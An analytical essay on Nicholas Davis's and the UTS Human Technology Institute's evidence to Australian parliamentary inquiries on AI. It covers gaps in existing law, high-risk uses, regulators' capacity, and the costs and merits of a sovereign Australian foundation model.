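# Nicholas Davis's evidence to Australian parliamentary inquiries on artificial intelligence

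## The inquiries and the evidence Davis and his institute gave

Nicholas Davis is a professor of emerging technology at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS) and co-director of its Human Technology Institute (HTI), which works on the law and policy of artificial intelligence. On 21 May 2024 he gave evidence to an Australian Senate committee on the country's adoption of AI. At the hearing, a senator asked him about the cost of an Australian foundation model, the kind of large general-purpose system that products such as ChatGPT run on, and he sent the committee a written answer in June. HTI has also sent a longer series of submissions and letters to parliaments in Canberra, Sydney and Adelaide, and its staff have appeared as witnesses. Davis's name is on very little of that material, so identifying his own arguments first requires establishing who gave which evidence to which inquiry.

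Davis came to the subject from forecasting rather than law. He was Head of Society and Innovation at the World Economic Forum from 2014 to 2019. In a letter to a South Australian committee, Edward Santow (2023) described Davis's expertise as "strategic foresight for emerging technologies". Santow co-founded HTI with Davis, and they direct it together. As Australia's Human Rights Commissioner from 2016 to 2021, Santow led a three-year national consultation on human rights and technology. Its final report, which reached the federal parliament in May 2021, covered the use of AI in government and business decisions and the creation of an AI Safety Commissioner. Some of HTI's legal agenda therefore dates from Santow's earlier job, and it would be a mistake to credit it to Davis by default.

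### The Senate inquiry of 2024

According to the Australian Government (2026), the Senate established the Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence on 26 March 2024. A select committee is set up for one inquiry and ends once it has reported. The membership page of the Australian Senate's *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) lists Tony Sheldon of the governing Labor Party as chair and David Shoebridge of the Greens as deputy chair.

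A committee may inquire only into what its terms of reference cover. The Parliament of Australia's *Terms of reference* for this inquiry has seven headings under a general instruction to examine the "opportunities and impacts" of AI for Australia:

- recent trends, generative AI in particular
- risks and harms, including bias, discrimination and error
- international approaches to reducing risk
- beneficial uses, for example in health and climate management
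- a responsible AI industry in Australia
- threats to democracy and to trust in institutions from generative AI
- environmental impacts

No heading is specifically about the adequacy of existing Australian law or a national foundation model. Davis's evidence on the law fits most easily under risks and harms, and his answer on a national model fits most easily under industry.

People and organisations can also send in written statements, called submissions. The Parliament of Australia's *Submissions and additional information* lists 245 numbered entries, from OpenAI, Google and Meta to trade unions, government departments and private citizens, nine of whom withheld their names. The entry for Submission 69 reads "Professor Edward Santow, Human Technology Institute, UTS" and does not name Davis. Submission 62 came from UTS's Faculty of Engineering and Information Technology, not from HTI.

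The committee then chooses witnesses and questions them in public. *Jobs and elections already affected by AI, Senate committee hears* (Johnson, 2024) reported that it sat in Canberra and Sydney in the week of Davis's appearance. On the day Davis appeared, senators also heard from the Australian Council of Trade Unions and three individual unions. Joseph Longo, chair of the corporate regulator ASIC, tabled documents that day, including a speech he had given at an HTI symposium in January and his opening address to a symposium for AI regulators that ASIC and UTS were holding the same day. Longo's speeches are not HTI evidence, but they indicate that the institute had the attention of at least one major regulator before Davis testified.

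When a witness needs time or figures to reply, a senator can put a question "on notice" and the witness answers in writing. Senators can also send written questions after a hearing. The committee published 59 such answers. The third, in the Parliament of Australia's *Additional Documents*, is "Professor Davis, Costs of sovereign foundation models". In it, Davis answers a question that David Pocock, an independent senator, asked on 21 May. The committee received the answer on 26 June. On 20 May, Pocock and another senator had asked CSIRO, the national science agency, about the technology for large language models, so Davis evidently did not prompt Pocock's interest in what Australia could build.

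The committee gave the Senate an interim report in October 2024 and its final report in November. Cyber Daily's *Select committee on adopting AI makes 13 key recommendations* (2024) dates the tabling of the final report to 27 November and puts its length at 222 pages, including a dissent by two opposition senators and additional comments from the Greens and from Pocock. The government decides which recommendations to accept and sets out its position in a formal response, which it tabled on 1 April 2026, sixteen months after the final report.

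### Evidence to other parliamentary bodies

HTI had been writing to parliaments about AI well before the Senate took up the subject. On 21 August 2023 Santow wrote on its behalf to South Australia's Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. He said HTI had not produced a formal submission, but offered oral evidence or a briefing. He also referred the committee to the 2021 human rights report and attached two existing documents, HTI's recent submission to the federal Department of Industry, Science and Resources on "safe and responsible AI" and a model law for facial recognition that HTI had published in September 2022. Santow alone signed the letter, which mentions Davis only as a co-founder with a useful background.

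HTI's evidence in New South Wales was oral. On 11 March 2024, Santow and Sophie Farthing, the head of HTI's Policy Lab, appeared before Portfolio Committee No. 1, a committee of the state's upper house that was holding its own AI inquiry. The NSW Legislative Council's *Hearing Schedule* (2024) lists submission numbers for most witnesses but only a dash for these two. According to the transcript, the NSW Legislative Council's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in New South Wales* (2024), Santow called reform of state law and policy urgent and asked for stronger incentives and more capability within agencies to apply the state's existing AI Assurance Framework. He also disclosed that he sat on the state government's AI Review Committee, so he was partly assessing a system he helped to run.

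In that session, Santow told the committee that the federal government was basing its reforms on accountability, transparency and testing, and that "leading reports" had influenced those principles. His example was the human rights report that he and Farthing had worked on. He may well be right, but he was speaking about his own work, so his statement is not independent evidence that the report changed policy.

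For other bodies the main record is HTI's own. The Human Technology Institute's *Please see our recent policy submissions*, a dated web page, includes submissions to several parliamentary committees on privacy, digital identity, social media and surveillance at work. An updated version, the Human Technology Institute's *Our recent policy submissions*, adds one from June 2026 on a bill to automate decisions in the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for disabled Australians. Neither page has the names of individual authors. With the parliamentary records, they yield this list:

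| Date | Body | Evidence | Name on the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 August 2023 | South Australian Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence | Letter with two attachments | Edward Santow, for HTI |
| January 2024 | Senate Economics Committee | Submission on the Digital ID Bill | HTI |
| 11 March 2024 | NSW Legislative Council, Portfolio Committee No. 1 | Oral evidence on AI in the state | Edward Santow and Sophie Farthing, HTI |
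| 2024 | Senate Select Committee on Adopting AI | Submission 69 | Edward Santow, HTI |
| 21 May 2024 | Senate Select Committee on Adopting AI | Oral evidence | Nicholas Davis |
| 26 June 2024 (received) | Senate Select Committee on Adopting AI | Written answer to Senator Pocock | Nicholas Davis |
| July 2024 | Joint Select Committee on Social Media and Australian Society | Submission on age verification and on journalism's role against misinformation | HTI |
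| October 2024 | Legal and Constitutional Affairs Committee | Submission on the privacy amendment bill | HTI |
| February 2026 | NSW parliamentary inquiry into a workers compensation bill | Submission on AI-enabled work allocation and surveillance | HTI |
| June 2026 | Senate Community Affairs Legislation Committee | Submission on automated decisions in the NDIS | HTI |

HTI also sends submissions to government departments, which are easy to confuse with evidence to Parliament. It sent its October 2024 paper on mandatory guardrails to the industry department. The guardrails were ten binding duties that the government had proposed a month earlier for high-risk AI. HTI sent its January 2025 paper on automated government decisions to the Attorney-General's Department.

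Three other federal inquiries covered related topics. The House of Representatives examined the digital transformation of workplaces in 2024. The Parliament of Australia's *Public hearings* for that inquiry, which ran from 26 June to 1 November, lists neither Davis nor anyone from HTI as a witness. Three academics appeared on 26 July for Trustworthy Digital Society, a joint venture of UTS and the University of New South Wales that is separate from HTI.

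The Joint Committee of Public Accounts and Audit, which scrutinises federal spending and administration, reported on AI in the public service in March 2025 (Department of the House of Representatives, *Audit Committee recommends whole of government framework for AI use*, 2025). HTI's web pages contain no submission to that committee, but they also omit Submission 69, so the absence is only weak evidence that HTI did not make one.

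The newest of the three inquiries began after HTI's latest listed submission. Both houses set up a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 20 August 2026, according to *From patchwork to playbook*, a law firm's briefing by Webb, Newcomb and colleagues (2026). Dynamic Business reported in *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* that the committee had delivered its final report by 24 November. No public record yet links Davis or HTI to the committee's evidence.

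### Davis's words and the institute's

Only two items in the table are Davis's own, what he said on 21 May 2024 and the answer he sent afterwards. Of the 59 answers the Senate committee published, his is the only one listed under a person's name. The other 58 are listed under companies, agencies or institutes, even where a single official had taken the question at the hearing. The label may only reflect a clerk's choice, but on the official record the case about a sovereign foundation model is Professor Davis's, not HTI's.

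Submission 69 states HTI's position under Santow's name. As co-director, Davis presumably agreed with most of it, and he may have drafted parts, but the listing is not evidence of either. The same is true of the submissions that HTI filed without a named author. Senate reports usually cite submissions by number and oral evidence by witness and date, so readers can tell which of the two a committee is using.

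It is harder to establish whether any of this changed anyone's mind. The committee received 245 submissions, including ones from the Australian Human Rights Commission, the Law Council of Australia and the Human Rights Law Centre, and could have found most proposals for regulating AI in more than one of them. A recommendation that matches HTI's position is therefore not enough to show that HTI influenced it. That would take more specific evidence, such as a citation at the point where the committee reaches its view.

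### The basic terms

*Generative AI* is software that produces new text, images, sound or code in response to a request. Much other AI sorts or scores things instead. Facial recognition systems, for example, which are the subject of HTI's model law, compare one face with others.

A *foundation model*, also called a "general-purpose AI model", is a large model that a developer trains once, at great expense, on a very broad collection of data, and that others can then adapt to narrower jobs. Most generative products are now built on one. The word "sovereign" in the title of Davis's answer is ambiguous, because a country might want to control the AI it uses, adapt an existing model or train its own. These options differ enormously in cost, and training a model from scratch costs much more than adapting one.

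*High-risk AI* is AI whose use could seriously harm people's safety, rights or livelihoods. On this definition, the risk depends more on how the software is used than on the software itself. The same foundation model can draft a birthday message or rank job applicants, and only the ranking is a plausible target for special legal duties. People disagree about which uses should count as high-risk, and some doubt that the category should be defined in terms of AI at all.

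Lyria Bennett Moses, a law professor at the University of New South Wales, put that doubt to the state committee on the panel she shared with Santow and Farthing. She argued that AI is too poorly defined and too unstable a category for regulation to target. Her example was robodebt, the federal scheme that used automated calculations to pursue welfare recipients for debts many of them did not owe. Critics often attacked it as AI. Yet when the federal government issued its AI ethics principles, the argument was that they did not apply to robodebt because it was not AI, which Bennett Moses conceded was "technically correct". A law that begins with a technical definition of AI could fail to cover a similar scheme for the same reason.

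Santow had cited robodebt a few minutes earlier as an example of the harm that "AI and automation" can do together. That broader wording avoids some of the difficulty. HTI's later submissions on government decisions use the term *automated decision-making*, which covers software that makes or supports decisions about people, whether or not it contains AI.

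## Gaps in the law, high-risk uses and the capacity of regulators

*Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (Davis, Farthing and Santow, 2023), dated 9 August 2023, sets out HTI's argument about regulation most fully. HTI wrote this submission for the federal industry department, not for Parliament, and Santow attached it to his South Australian letter. The authors are listed alphabetically, so nothing indicates which parts Davis wrote.

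### Laws that already apply

Australian law is mostly technology-neutral, meaning that it prohibits conduct regardless of the tool used. A bank that refuses home loans because of applicants' race breaks the law whether a clerk or a program makes the decision. Davis and colleagues therefore want the government to begin by working out how existing laws apply to AI, and to fill most gaps with rules that are also technology-neutral. Where a law is sound but isn't applied properly, they want the government to raise the problem with the responsible regulators and courts. They would have Parliament legislate for a particular technology only where neutral law is inadequate, as they think it is for facial recognition. Five days later, the same three people argued more bluntly in the University of Technology Sydney's *Do we need a new law for AI?* (2023) that regulation is crucial, but Australia could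 first try enforcing the laws it has.

In two of their cases, existing laws worked. In 2020 the Federal Court found that Trivago, a hotel comparison site, had misled customers by claiming to help them find the cheapest rates. Its algorithm gave significant weight to how much each booking site paid Trivago per click, and customers overpaid by $38 million. The court imposed penalties of $44.7 million under ordinary consumer law. In 2021 the privacy regulator found that Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, had breached privacy law by collecting Australians' biometric information from the internet without their consent. It separately found that the Australian Federal Police had broken the law by using Clearview's service. In both cases a regulator investigated, so the people affected did not have to work out for themselves what the software was doing.

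Davis and colleagues use the word "gap" broadly. It covers cases where there is no rule, where there is a rule but the regulator has no power to find out how an AI system works, where a lawful use may do enough harm to justify changing the law, and where the penalty for an unlawful use may be too small to deter a company that can do damage at scale. They also think government and industry have relied too much on voluntary measures such as ethics principles, which in their view have had little effect.

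They asked the government to commission an inventory of the gaps, limited to areas of serious harm and public concern, and did not offer a full one themselves. They also asked it to take stock of the recommendations from earlier reviews by the consumer regulator, the Human Rights Commission and the Attorney-General's Department. The government had not formally responded to most of those recommendations.

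HTI later published a rough estimate of the gap's size. On the afternoon of 21 May 2024, the day Davis gave evidence to the Senate committee, HTI and the corporate regulator ASIC held a roundtable for 40 people from regulators, companies, civil society and the law. According to the Human Technology Institute's *Insights from the ASIC x UTS* (2024), participants thought existing law suitably covered 63% of AI harms and the other 37% needed major reform or new legislation. These figures are the impressions of invited experts, and they don't measure how serious each harm is. HTI states that the summary does not represent its own views, ASIC's or any participant's.

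### A refused loan

Before the roundtable, participants received a case study about FastCash Loans, a fictional lender with a turnover above $50 million. FastCash combines customers' banking data with other information, some of it from a data broker called GiantEye. It does not know whether GiantEye collected its data legally or whether the data is accurate. A third party's AI tool then decides which loans to offer, with the aim of maximising revenue. Unknown to FastCash, someone has tampered with the tool's training data, and its assessments are wrong.

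Vihaan Anad, a recent migrant in a regional area, applies to FastCash for a loan to pay for his daughter's urgent operation and consents to the use of GiantEye's data. FastCash rejects his application by automated email within 24 hours. When he asks why, the company replies only that its tool rated him ineligible. A staff member takes up his complaint, cannot find out how the tool produced this result, and confirms the refusal.

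Anad suspects discrimination, and discrimination law applies to lenders. But he would need to show that his race or national origin played a part in the decision, and nobody at FastCash can tell him which factors did. If the tool marked him down because he lives outside a city or was likely to bring in too little revenue, he may have no discrimination claim.

Privacy law helps him a little more. His consent weakens a complaint about how FastCash used the data, but the Clearview decision suggests that he could challenge how GiantEye collected it. He might get inaccurate data corrected, but FastCash would still not have to lend to him.

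Consumer protection law would help if FastCash had told applicants that its tool looked for the loan that suited them best, since the facts would then resemble those in the Trivago case. Without such a false promise, the claim is much weaker. The specific rules on consumer credit are mainly meant to stop lenders from making unsuitable loans, but Anad's complaint is that he did not get a loan. ASIC could pursue FastCash for failing in its duties as a licensee, and perhaps its directors too, but that would be ASIC's case and would probably come years later, and the operation is urgent.

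Several laws support Anad's case, but he has none of the facts he needs to use them. FastCash's ignorance of its own tool should count against the company, but in practice protects it. Human Technology Institute participants described a similar problem more generally, saying that the burden of bringing a claim falls on individuals, who often do not know that anyone has breached their rights and struggle to prove causation, liability and loss.

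Some of HTI's proposals would help Anad more than others. In 2023 Davis and colleagues wanted any use of AI with a legal or similarly significant effect to be transparent and explainable, with accessible ways to complain. This would probably help Anad most, because he would learn which claim he had. *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia* (Farthing, Perry and colleagues, 2024), HTI's response to the government's guardrails proposal, added two legal devices. Davis did not co-write that paper.

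One option is a rebuttable presumption that whoever is responsible for a decision made with AI is legally liable for its impact. FastCash could no longer simply blame the tool's supplier or the tampering, and would have to prove that it should not be liable. Stephen Jones, then Assistant Treasurer, told the symposium that companies cannot outsource responsibility to a machine. The regulators there were less sure that the law already ensured this, and thought corporate liability might need reform.

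The other is a "piggy-back" provision, modelled on Victoria's human rights charter. Someone who already had grounds to sue could add a breach of the AI guardrails to the case. It would not create a new right to sue, so Anad would still need another viable claim.

### The case for relying on existing law

In much of their evidence to the Senate committee, industry bodies started from HTI's premise but reached a more cautious conclusion. The Parliament of Australia's *Regulating the AI industry in Australia*, a chapter of the committee's final report, quotes the broadcaster SBS as saying that a standalone AI law was not necessarily required and that Australia could avoid duplication by using existing frameworks. The Financial Services Council did not want companies "unduly burdened with red tape" where rules for their industry already dealt with the risks. DIGI, which represents digital companies,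 wanted the government to consider clarifying and strengthening existing frameworks before it enacted any AI-specific law.

Lorraine Finlay, the Human Rights Commissioner, proposed a similar sequence. She told the committee that discrimination law already applied to new technology, and that specific regulation should follow where AI had opened a real gap. Companies have an obvious interest in avoiding a new law they would have to comply with, but her evidence makes it hard to dismiss the argument as mere self-interest.

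HTI partly shares this position, despite the calls for an "AI Act". Davis and colleagues rejected a single statute containing every legal obligation on AI and advised against copying the structure and text of the European Union's Act, though they wanted Australians to have equivalent protection. Their Australian AI Act would be framework legislation that defines key terms, sets up a new commissioner, amends other laws, and lets the minister make more detailed rules that are easier to update than a statute. In October 2024, Farthing and colleagues took no view on the overall balance between technology-neutral and AI-specific law, but considered that either framework legislation or a new economy-wide Act could implement the guardrails. The Senate committee chose the economy-wide Act.

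HTI and DIGI disagree mostly about timing. DIGI wanted the existing law clarified first. Davis and colleagues asked for the analysis of gaps and for the Act in the same submission, so they were arguing for the Act before anyone had worked out what it needed to cover. The roundtable gave DIGI's position some support. Participants ranked uncertainty about how existing laws apply as the biggest barrier to dealing with AI harms, followed by poor understanding of existing duties. Regulators could reduce both by publishing guidance or winning a few test cases, without waiting for Parliament.

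However, guidance would not have told Anad why he lost his loan. HTI's better reply to the industry case is that a law gives an injured person little protection if they cannot find out the facts they need to use it. The quoted evidence from DIGI and SBS does not address this.

HTI also argues that regulation would make people more willing to adopt AI. Davis and colleagues cite a survey by the University of Queensland and KPMG in which only 34% of Australians were willing to trust AI systems and only 35% thought current safeguards adequate. The Australian Information Industry Association instead blamed talk of risk for holding companies and workers back, according to AAP's *AI race being lost in climate of fear, inquiry told*, although its *Submission to the Select Committee on adopting Artificial Intelligence* (2024) supported regulation that could adapt as the technology advanced. The survey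 shows that Australians are wary of AI, but neither side produced much evidence on whether a new Act would change their minds.

### Which uses count as high-risk, and who must act

To decide which uses of AI a law should treat as high-risk, Davis and colleagues would consider each use's likely effect on Australia's democratic system and on rights that the law already protects, including human, consumer, employment and property rights. They would then assess how severe and how likely the harm is. Unwanted soft-drink advertising is a minor harm, for example, while racial discrimination in a home loan is a severe one. Harms that are both severe and likely rank highest, but either severity or likelihood alone is enough to make a risk serious.

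The risk an AI system creates depends as much on the people around it as on the software. A company that uses AI to study consumers' tastes before designing a product creates little risk, but a judge who consults an AI prediction of reoffending before deciding on bail creates a great deal. An assessor would have to consider how much the prediction influences the judge as well as how accurate it is.

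By October 2024 HTI had a more detailed test. Farthing and colleagues proposed a matrix in which an assessor weighs these factors together:

- whether the context of use is generally high-risk
- effects on human rights, as an existing federal Act of 2011 defines them
- risks to health, safety, money and property
- legal or similarly significant effects on a person
- harm to groups or to the collective rights of cultural groups
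- harm to the economy, society, the environment, the rule of law or democracy
- likely public benefits
- the severity, extent and likelihood of each effect

The main change from 2023 is the use of international human rights law as the foundation. Australia has no federal human rights act, but HTI points out that courts and other bodies have spent decades defining these rights, and that human rights law includes a method for weighing them against commercial interests. FastCash's tool would very probably count as high-risk, since it can determine whether a family gets urgent credit.

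The list has no weights, so two companies could in good faith rate the same system differently, and each company makes the first assessment of its own products. HTI would let a developer or deployer ask an independent authority to review its assessment, but a company that has wrongly rated its system as low-risk has little reason to ask. According to the Parliament of Australia chapter, respondents to the government's 2023 consultation had warned that self-assessment could understate risk. As a stronger safeguard, HTI would let the minister declare a system or technology high-risk, or prohibit it, where it unjustifiably restricts human rights. HTI also opposes a blanket exemption for defence and security agencies. These agencies would have to apply to an independent body for an exception.

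Farthing and colleagues would borrow the definition of AI from a leading jurisdiction such as the EU. That would be convenient for companies that operate both there and in Australia, but Bennett Moses's objection about robodebt would still apply to the guardrails.

The duties would go to whoever has the knowledge and influence to control a risk. Davis and colleagues distinguish developers, who create AI products, from deployers, who use them in ways that affect people. They admit the division is untidy, since an academic who invents a way to identify people by voice is a researcher, but becomes a developer by selling it and a deployer by using it in the lab. In the loan case, the tool's supplier is the developer and FastCash is the deployer, but GiantEye, the source of the doubtful data, is not clearly either.

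For high-risk systems, HTI's 2024 paper proposed requiring both developers and deployers to take reasonable steps to comply with the guardrails. It also proposed two further guardrails: a plan for safely retiring a system and, in some settings, consultation with the people it affects. Companies that complied could get preference in government contracts and some reduction in liability. The 2023 submission proposed a structured check of risks and controls for industry, called an assurance framework, based on the one New South Wales uses for its own agencies. Those agencies assess smaller projects themselves, and a review committee examines projects worth more than $5 million.

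HTI's model law for facial recognition is much stricter than its other scheme, which allows high-risk uses with extra duties. Anyone developing or deploying facial recognition would have to complete an impact assessment, and the law would normally prohibit uses assessed as high-risk. Exceptions would cover some policing and national security uses, genuine research, and uses that the regulator considers justified under human rights law, such as a tool that helps blind people read the emotions of those around them.

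Tests based on uses are hard to apply to generative AI because a foundation model has no single use. In 2023 Davis and colleagues dealt with generative AI mainly through existing law. They saw at least an apparent legal problem whenever a developer trains a model on private or copyrighted material, or a user types such material into it. As for outputs, the Federal Court had decided that an AI system cannot be an inventor under patent law. Their scheme would make a company that puts a general model to a high-risk use responsible as the deployer, and the developer responsible for what only the developer can know or change.

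That division works less well when the deployer is a criminal. When roundtable participants were asked which source of AI harm worried them most, 14 of 30 responses named malicious or misleading use. Participants were particularly concerned about models that manipulate people in conversation. Because scammers will not try to comply with guardrails, any preventive duty would have to fall on the model's developer, who is usually overseas. HTI's 2024 matrix covers models as well as the systems built on them, so it allows for such duties.

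### What regulators lack

Davis and colleagues thought existing regulators might need stronger powers to obtain information about AI systems. Their main institutional proposal was an independent AI Commissioner, who would advise regulators, government and business, watch for new risks, and coordinate policy across federal and state governments. These functions are advisory and include no power to investigate or fine companies. The idea came from the Human Rights Commission's 2021 report, and the three disclosed in their submission that two of them had been responsible for that recommendation.

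On the evening of 21 May, after the roundtable, Davis chaired a public panel of four regulators: Joseph Longo of ASIC, Liza Carver of the competition and consumer regulator, eSafety Commissioner Julie Inman Grant and Privacy Commissioner Carly Kind. Their account of the problem was close to HTI's. Individual complaints largely determine where regulators act and spend money, yet AI can harm whole groups, and people often cannot tell that a system has violated their privacy. Kind's office had begun looking for breaches in other ways, such as posing as ordinary customers. Several regulators oversee the same platforms and data brokers, and most companies that make foundation models are outside Australia.

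The regulators wanted modernised privacy law, more technical staff, and more money to investigate and go to court. The wider roundtable gave resources less priority, ranking a lack of them fifth among ten barriers, lack of expertise seventh and overlapping responsibilities eighth, all well behind uncertainty about the law. The Human Technology Institute (HTI) recorded no request from the panel for an AI commissioner. Many roundtable participants liked the British approach, in which existing regulators stay in charge with more central coordination. The commissioner HTI proposed would be compatible with that approach and could supply expertise that each agency would otherwise have to hire separately, but would not fund the regulators' court cases.

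Longo also opposed treating AI as too complex to understand. In his opening remarks, tabled with the Senate committee, he said it was the job of government and regulators to ensure that AI systems are "explainable and transparent". In a case like Anad's, that would put some of the burden on the state. ASIC went further and told the committee that dedicated AI laws would help protect consumers, according to AAP.

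The panel suggested that civil society groups look for real cases of harm that would test the law and give regulators grounds to act, which would reach people like Anad more directly. It suggested the government could fund this work from larger penalties on companies that break the law.

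## Whether Australia should build its own foundation model

Most foundation models come from foreign companies, so Australian users depend on suppliers that Australian regulators struggle to reach. At the hearing on 21 May 2024, Davis gave senators three ways to deal with this. Australia could use the leading American models and accept limited information about their training data. It could use open-source models, which anyone can download and run, and accept weaker performance. Or it could develop its own model with Australian data and experts.

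Davis's written answer to Senator Pocock runs to at least 16 pages. The committee quoted and paraphrased it in the third chapter of its final report, *Developing the AI industry in Australia*, and this section relies on that account of his views. Pocock had asked about costs, but the committee quoted no cost figures from Davis's reply and took all of its figures from the science agency CSIRO.

### Three meanings of "sovereign"

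Davis separates three characteristics that people may have in mind when they call an AI system sovereign. A system can have more than one of them:

- The government controls it for its own secure use.
- Its developers built or trained it on national data, values and languages, for national purposes.
- Its developers trained it from scratch by or for the country, so that the government knows and oversees the training data and process.

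Control is probably the cheapest to get. A department could run a foreign open-source model on its own servers, where no overseas company could read its queries or switch the model off. But the department would not know everything that went into the model, and would still depend on foreign developers for the next version. The federal government has since moved some way in this direction. Its response to the Senate committee describes GovAI, a service launched in July 2025 that gives agencies a secure, Australian-based platform for customised AI tools, and GovAI Chat, a generative tool under government control.

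Adapting a model to national purposes, which engineers call fine-tuning, costs more because someone has to assemble the Australian data and pay for extra training. The adapted model might handle Australian slang or legal terms better, but it would keep much of what its original developer put into it, including faults that nobody in Australia knows about.

Training from scratch would give the government that missing knowledge, but at by far the highest price. It would not make Australia self-sufficient, because the chips in CSIRO's costings come from Nvidia, an American company. CSIRO has defined sovereign capability in two ways, which give different answers here. In its submission, CSIRO defined it as meeting the country's needs "in the absence of any inputs sourced from other countries", which rules out any model trained on imported chips. In a March 2024 report, it accepted that having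 the skills and options to manage models built offshore could sometimes be enough. Davis's categories are easier to use because each describes something a government could decide to pay for.

### The benefits and the advice against a "moonshot"

Davis thought sovereign AI had two main benefits. It could create specialised jobs and encourage innovation, and it could advance research and knowledge about developing and using foundation models, including the strategic and organisational side. He also pointed out that the mathematics behind language models has other uses, such as drug discovery, so the skills could apply to work that doesn't involve text.

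He listed six further benefits of a model that Australians develop or deploy locally:

- better privacy and security
- more control over data, computing power and environmental impact
- less dependence on foreign providers
- a design suited to specific national problems
- a better grasp of Australian law, culture and languages
- more public trust, and so more use of AI

Davis advised the government against a "moonshot-style effort" to build a foundation model. He favoured a range of policies to promote the development and use of foundation models and of AI more generally. He also wanted the government to ask independent experts for a detailed analysis of whether Australia should extend its AI capabilities, including in foundation models, and whether it could. The analysis would cover technical, economic and legal questions. He told the committee that sovereign models would require "clear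 laws" and effective regulation, which are HTI's main subject.

The advice is consistent with the list because most of the benefits do not depend on training a model from scratch. A department can improve privacy by running someone else's model on its own servers, and fine-tuning can teach a model Australian legal terms. The two benefits Davis ranked highest come from people doing difficult technical work. Adapting, testing and running models also involves such work, though it would teach people less about how to train one from scratch. Full knowledge of the training data is the main benefit that only a model built from scratch would guarantee.

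Davis also did not put a value on any of these benefits, at least in the evidence the committee reported. Listing them does not show whether they are worth a billion dollars, or whether the same money would achieve more in university research or hospital software. The analysis he wanted was meant to answer those questions.

The committee lists trust among the benefits Davis identified, citing page 4 of his reply. A few paragraphs later it attributes the point to him again, but the footnote cites a submission from the Australian National University's Integrated Artificial Intelligence Network. This is probably a mistake, as footnotes in the same chapter also assign the number 37 to submissions from two different organisations. The claim about trust does seem to be Davis's, but it is a conjecture. The Insurance Council of Australia offered a reason for it, that local systems could have Australian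 values built in. But a local model that gave bad answers could just as easily reduce trust.

### What the servers would cost

The committee received CSIRO's figures on 17 June 2024, nine days before Davis's reply. The Parliament of Australia lists them as an answer to a question from Senator Shoebridge about the agency's capacity to develop AI technologies. CSIRO began with the price of one Nvidia H100, then a leading chip for training AI, which it put at A$40,000 to A$50,000. A server containing eight of them cost about A$450,000.

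OpenAI has not published how many chips it used for ChatGPT, but outside estimates put the number at about 10,000 for the models that were recent in 2024. At eight chips to a server, that is 1,250 servers. For fine-tuning an existing model on Australian data, CSIRO assumed 50. The rest is multiplication:

| | Training from scratch | Adapting an existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | 1,250 | 50 |
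| Chips | 10,000 | 400 |
| Cost of servers | about A$563 million | A$22.5 million |
| CSIRO's total, with ancillary costs | approaching A$1 billion | about A$100 million |
| Share of total outside the servers | up to 44% | about 78% |

The last row is odd because adaptation needs one twenty-fifth of the servers but costs about a tenth as much overall. About A$77.5 million of the smaller estimate is for things other than servers. If these other costs had shrunk in proportion to the hardware, the total would have been about A$40 million. Some of them, such as a specialist team or a suitable building, may not be much lower for a smaller cluster. But the committee gives no breakdown, so the A$100 million is much harder to check than the A$563 million.

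Both totals also cover equipment rather than the cost of one finished model. Australia could use the same cluster to train several models, or could spend the money and produce one for which there was no demand. Developers also need data. HTI warned in 2023 about the legal problems of training on copyrighted material, and the Australian Government has since said it is not considering a copyright exemption for text and data mining. An Australian developer would therefore probably have to pay for at least some of its training material.

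At the May hearing, experts had suggested that Australia could develop a sovereign capability for around A$100 million in computing costs. On CSIRO's figures, that would pay for adapting an existing model, while building an Australian equivalent of ChatGPT would cost about ten times as much.

### An industry or a comparative advantage

Anton van den Hengel made the best case for building a model anyway. He is a professor at the University of Adelaide and chairs the Kingston AI Group, which made its own submission. On 16 July 2024 he told the committee that the reason to build a model was to create the infrastructure for an AI industry, and that the model itself would be a "subsidiary benefit". He also warned that profits from products built on foreign AI in mining and agriculture would go overseas, as the Australian earnings of Google, Facebook and Uber already did.

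Like Davis, van den Hengel valued the skills and jobs more than the model, and neither wanted the government to build it. Van den Hengel wanted public money to encourage private companies to develop models for commercial reasons. He was less patient with caution, however. The University of Adelaide's *'AI is the technology of our time'* (2024) quotes him blaming the country's "focus on risk instead of opportunity" for its slow adoption of AI, whereas Davis thought sovereign models would need clear laws.

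Van den Hengel's argument about training engineers holds even if the model is mediocre, since they would learn from building it. The argument about keeping mining profits in Australia requires a model good enough for mining companies to choose it over an American one, and other witnesses doubted that this was possible. The Australian Research Data Commons warned that a sub-par model would not deliver the benefits people wanted. Monash University saw no large Australian initiative that could compete, and preferred an open model built by an international consortium of governments and public scientists. That leaves the argument about training, which is sound, but engineers could learn many of the same skills by adapting existing models for a tenth of the price.

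The Productivity Commission, the federal government's independent economic adviser, had argued against a national model in January 2024. It based its view on comparative advantage, meaning what Australia produces relatively efficiently compared with other countries. General-purpose models need very large amounts of data and investment, so the commission thought Australia should concentrate on smaller, specialised models and on applications built on foreign models. It expected companies to develop and adopt AI largely without direct government help. It thought the government should regulate well, set an example in how it buys and uses AI, and make data easier to share safely.

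The committee agreed with the commission, and its Recommendation 4 follows that approach. Davis's advice is compatible with the recommendation but less definite, since he wanted experts to examine a question the commission thought it could already answer. Van den Hengel might reply that countries can create a comparative advantage by investing in one. A more practical weakness in the commission's position is that building applications on foreign models only works while foreigners are willing to supply them.

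### Costs and access in 2026

In June 2026 the United States government imposed export controls that stopped the supply of Fable and Mythos, the newest models from the American company Anthropic, over concerns that users could bypass their safety measures. It had lifted the controls by early July. Shen (2026), in *Why Australia shouldn't try to build its own AI*, adds that Australia had already waited two months for Mythos Preview, an earlier release restricted to trusted cybersecurity organisations.

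Shen still opposes an Australian attempt to build one of the most capable, or frontier, models, mainly because of the cost. CSIRO's 2024 prices are now out of date. Nvidia has released faster chips than the H100, and Shen cites a forecast that training a single frontier model will cost more than a billion US dollars by 2027. CSIRO priced a cluster rather than a single training run, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but a cluster sized to match OpenAI's in 2024 would be very unlikely to produce a leading model today. According to Shen, France, the United Arab Emirates, Japan, South Korea, India and Switzerland have all invested billions in domestic AI, and none has matched the best American or Chinese models.

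Davis's advice against a moonshot therefore looks even better than it did in 2024, at least for frontier models. His ranking of the benefits now looks weaker, because it placed reducing dependence on foreign providers below jobs and research. He had tied that ranking to the state of AI in Australia at the time, so he could rank reducing dependence higher now without contradicting himself.

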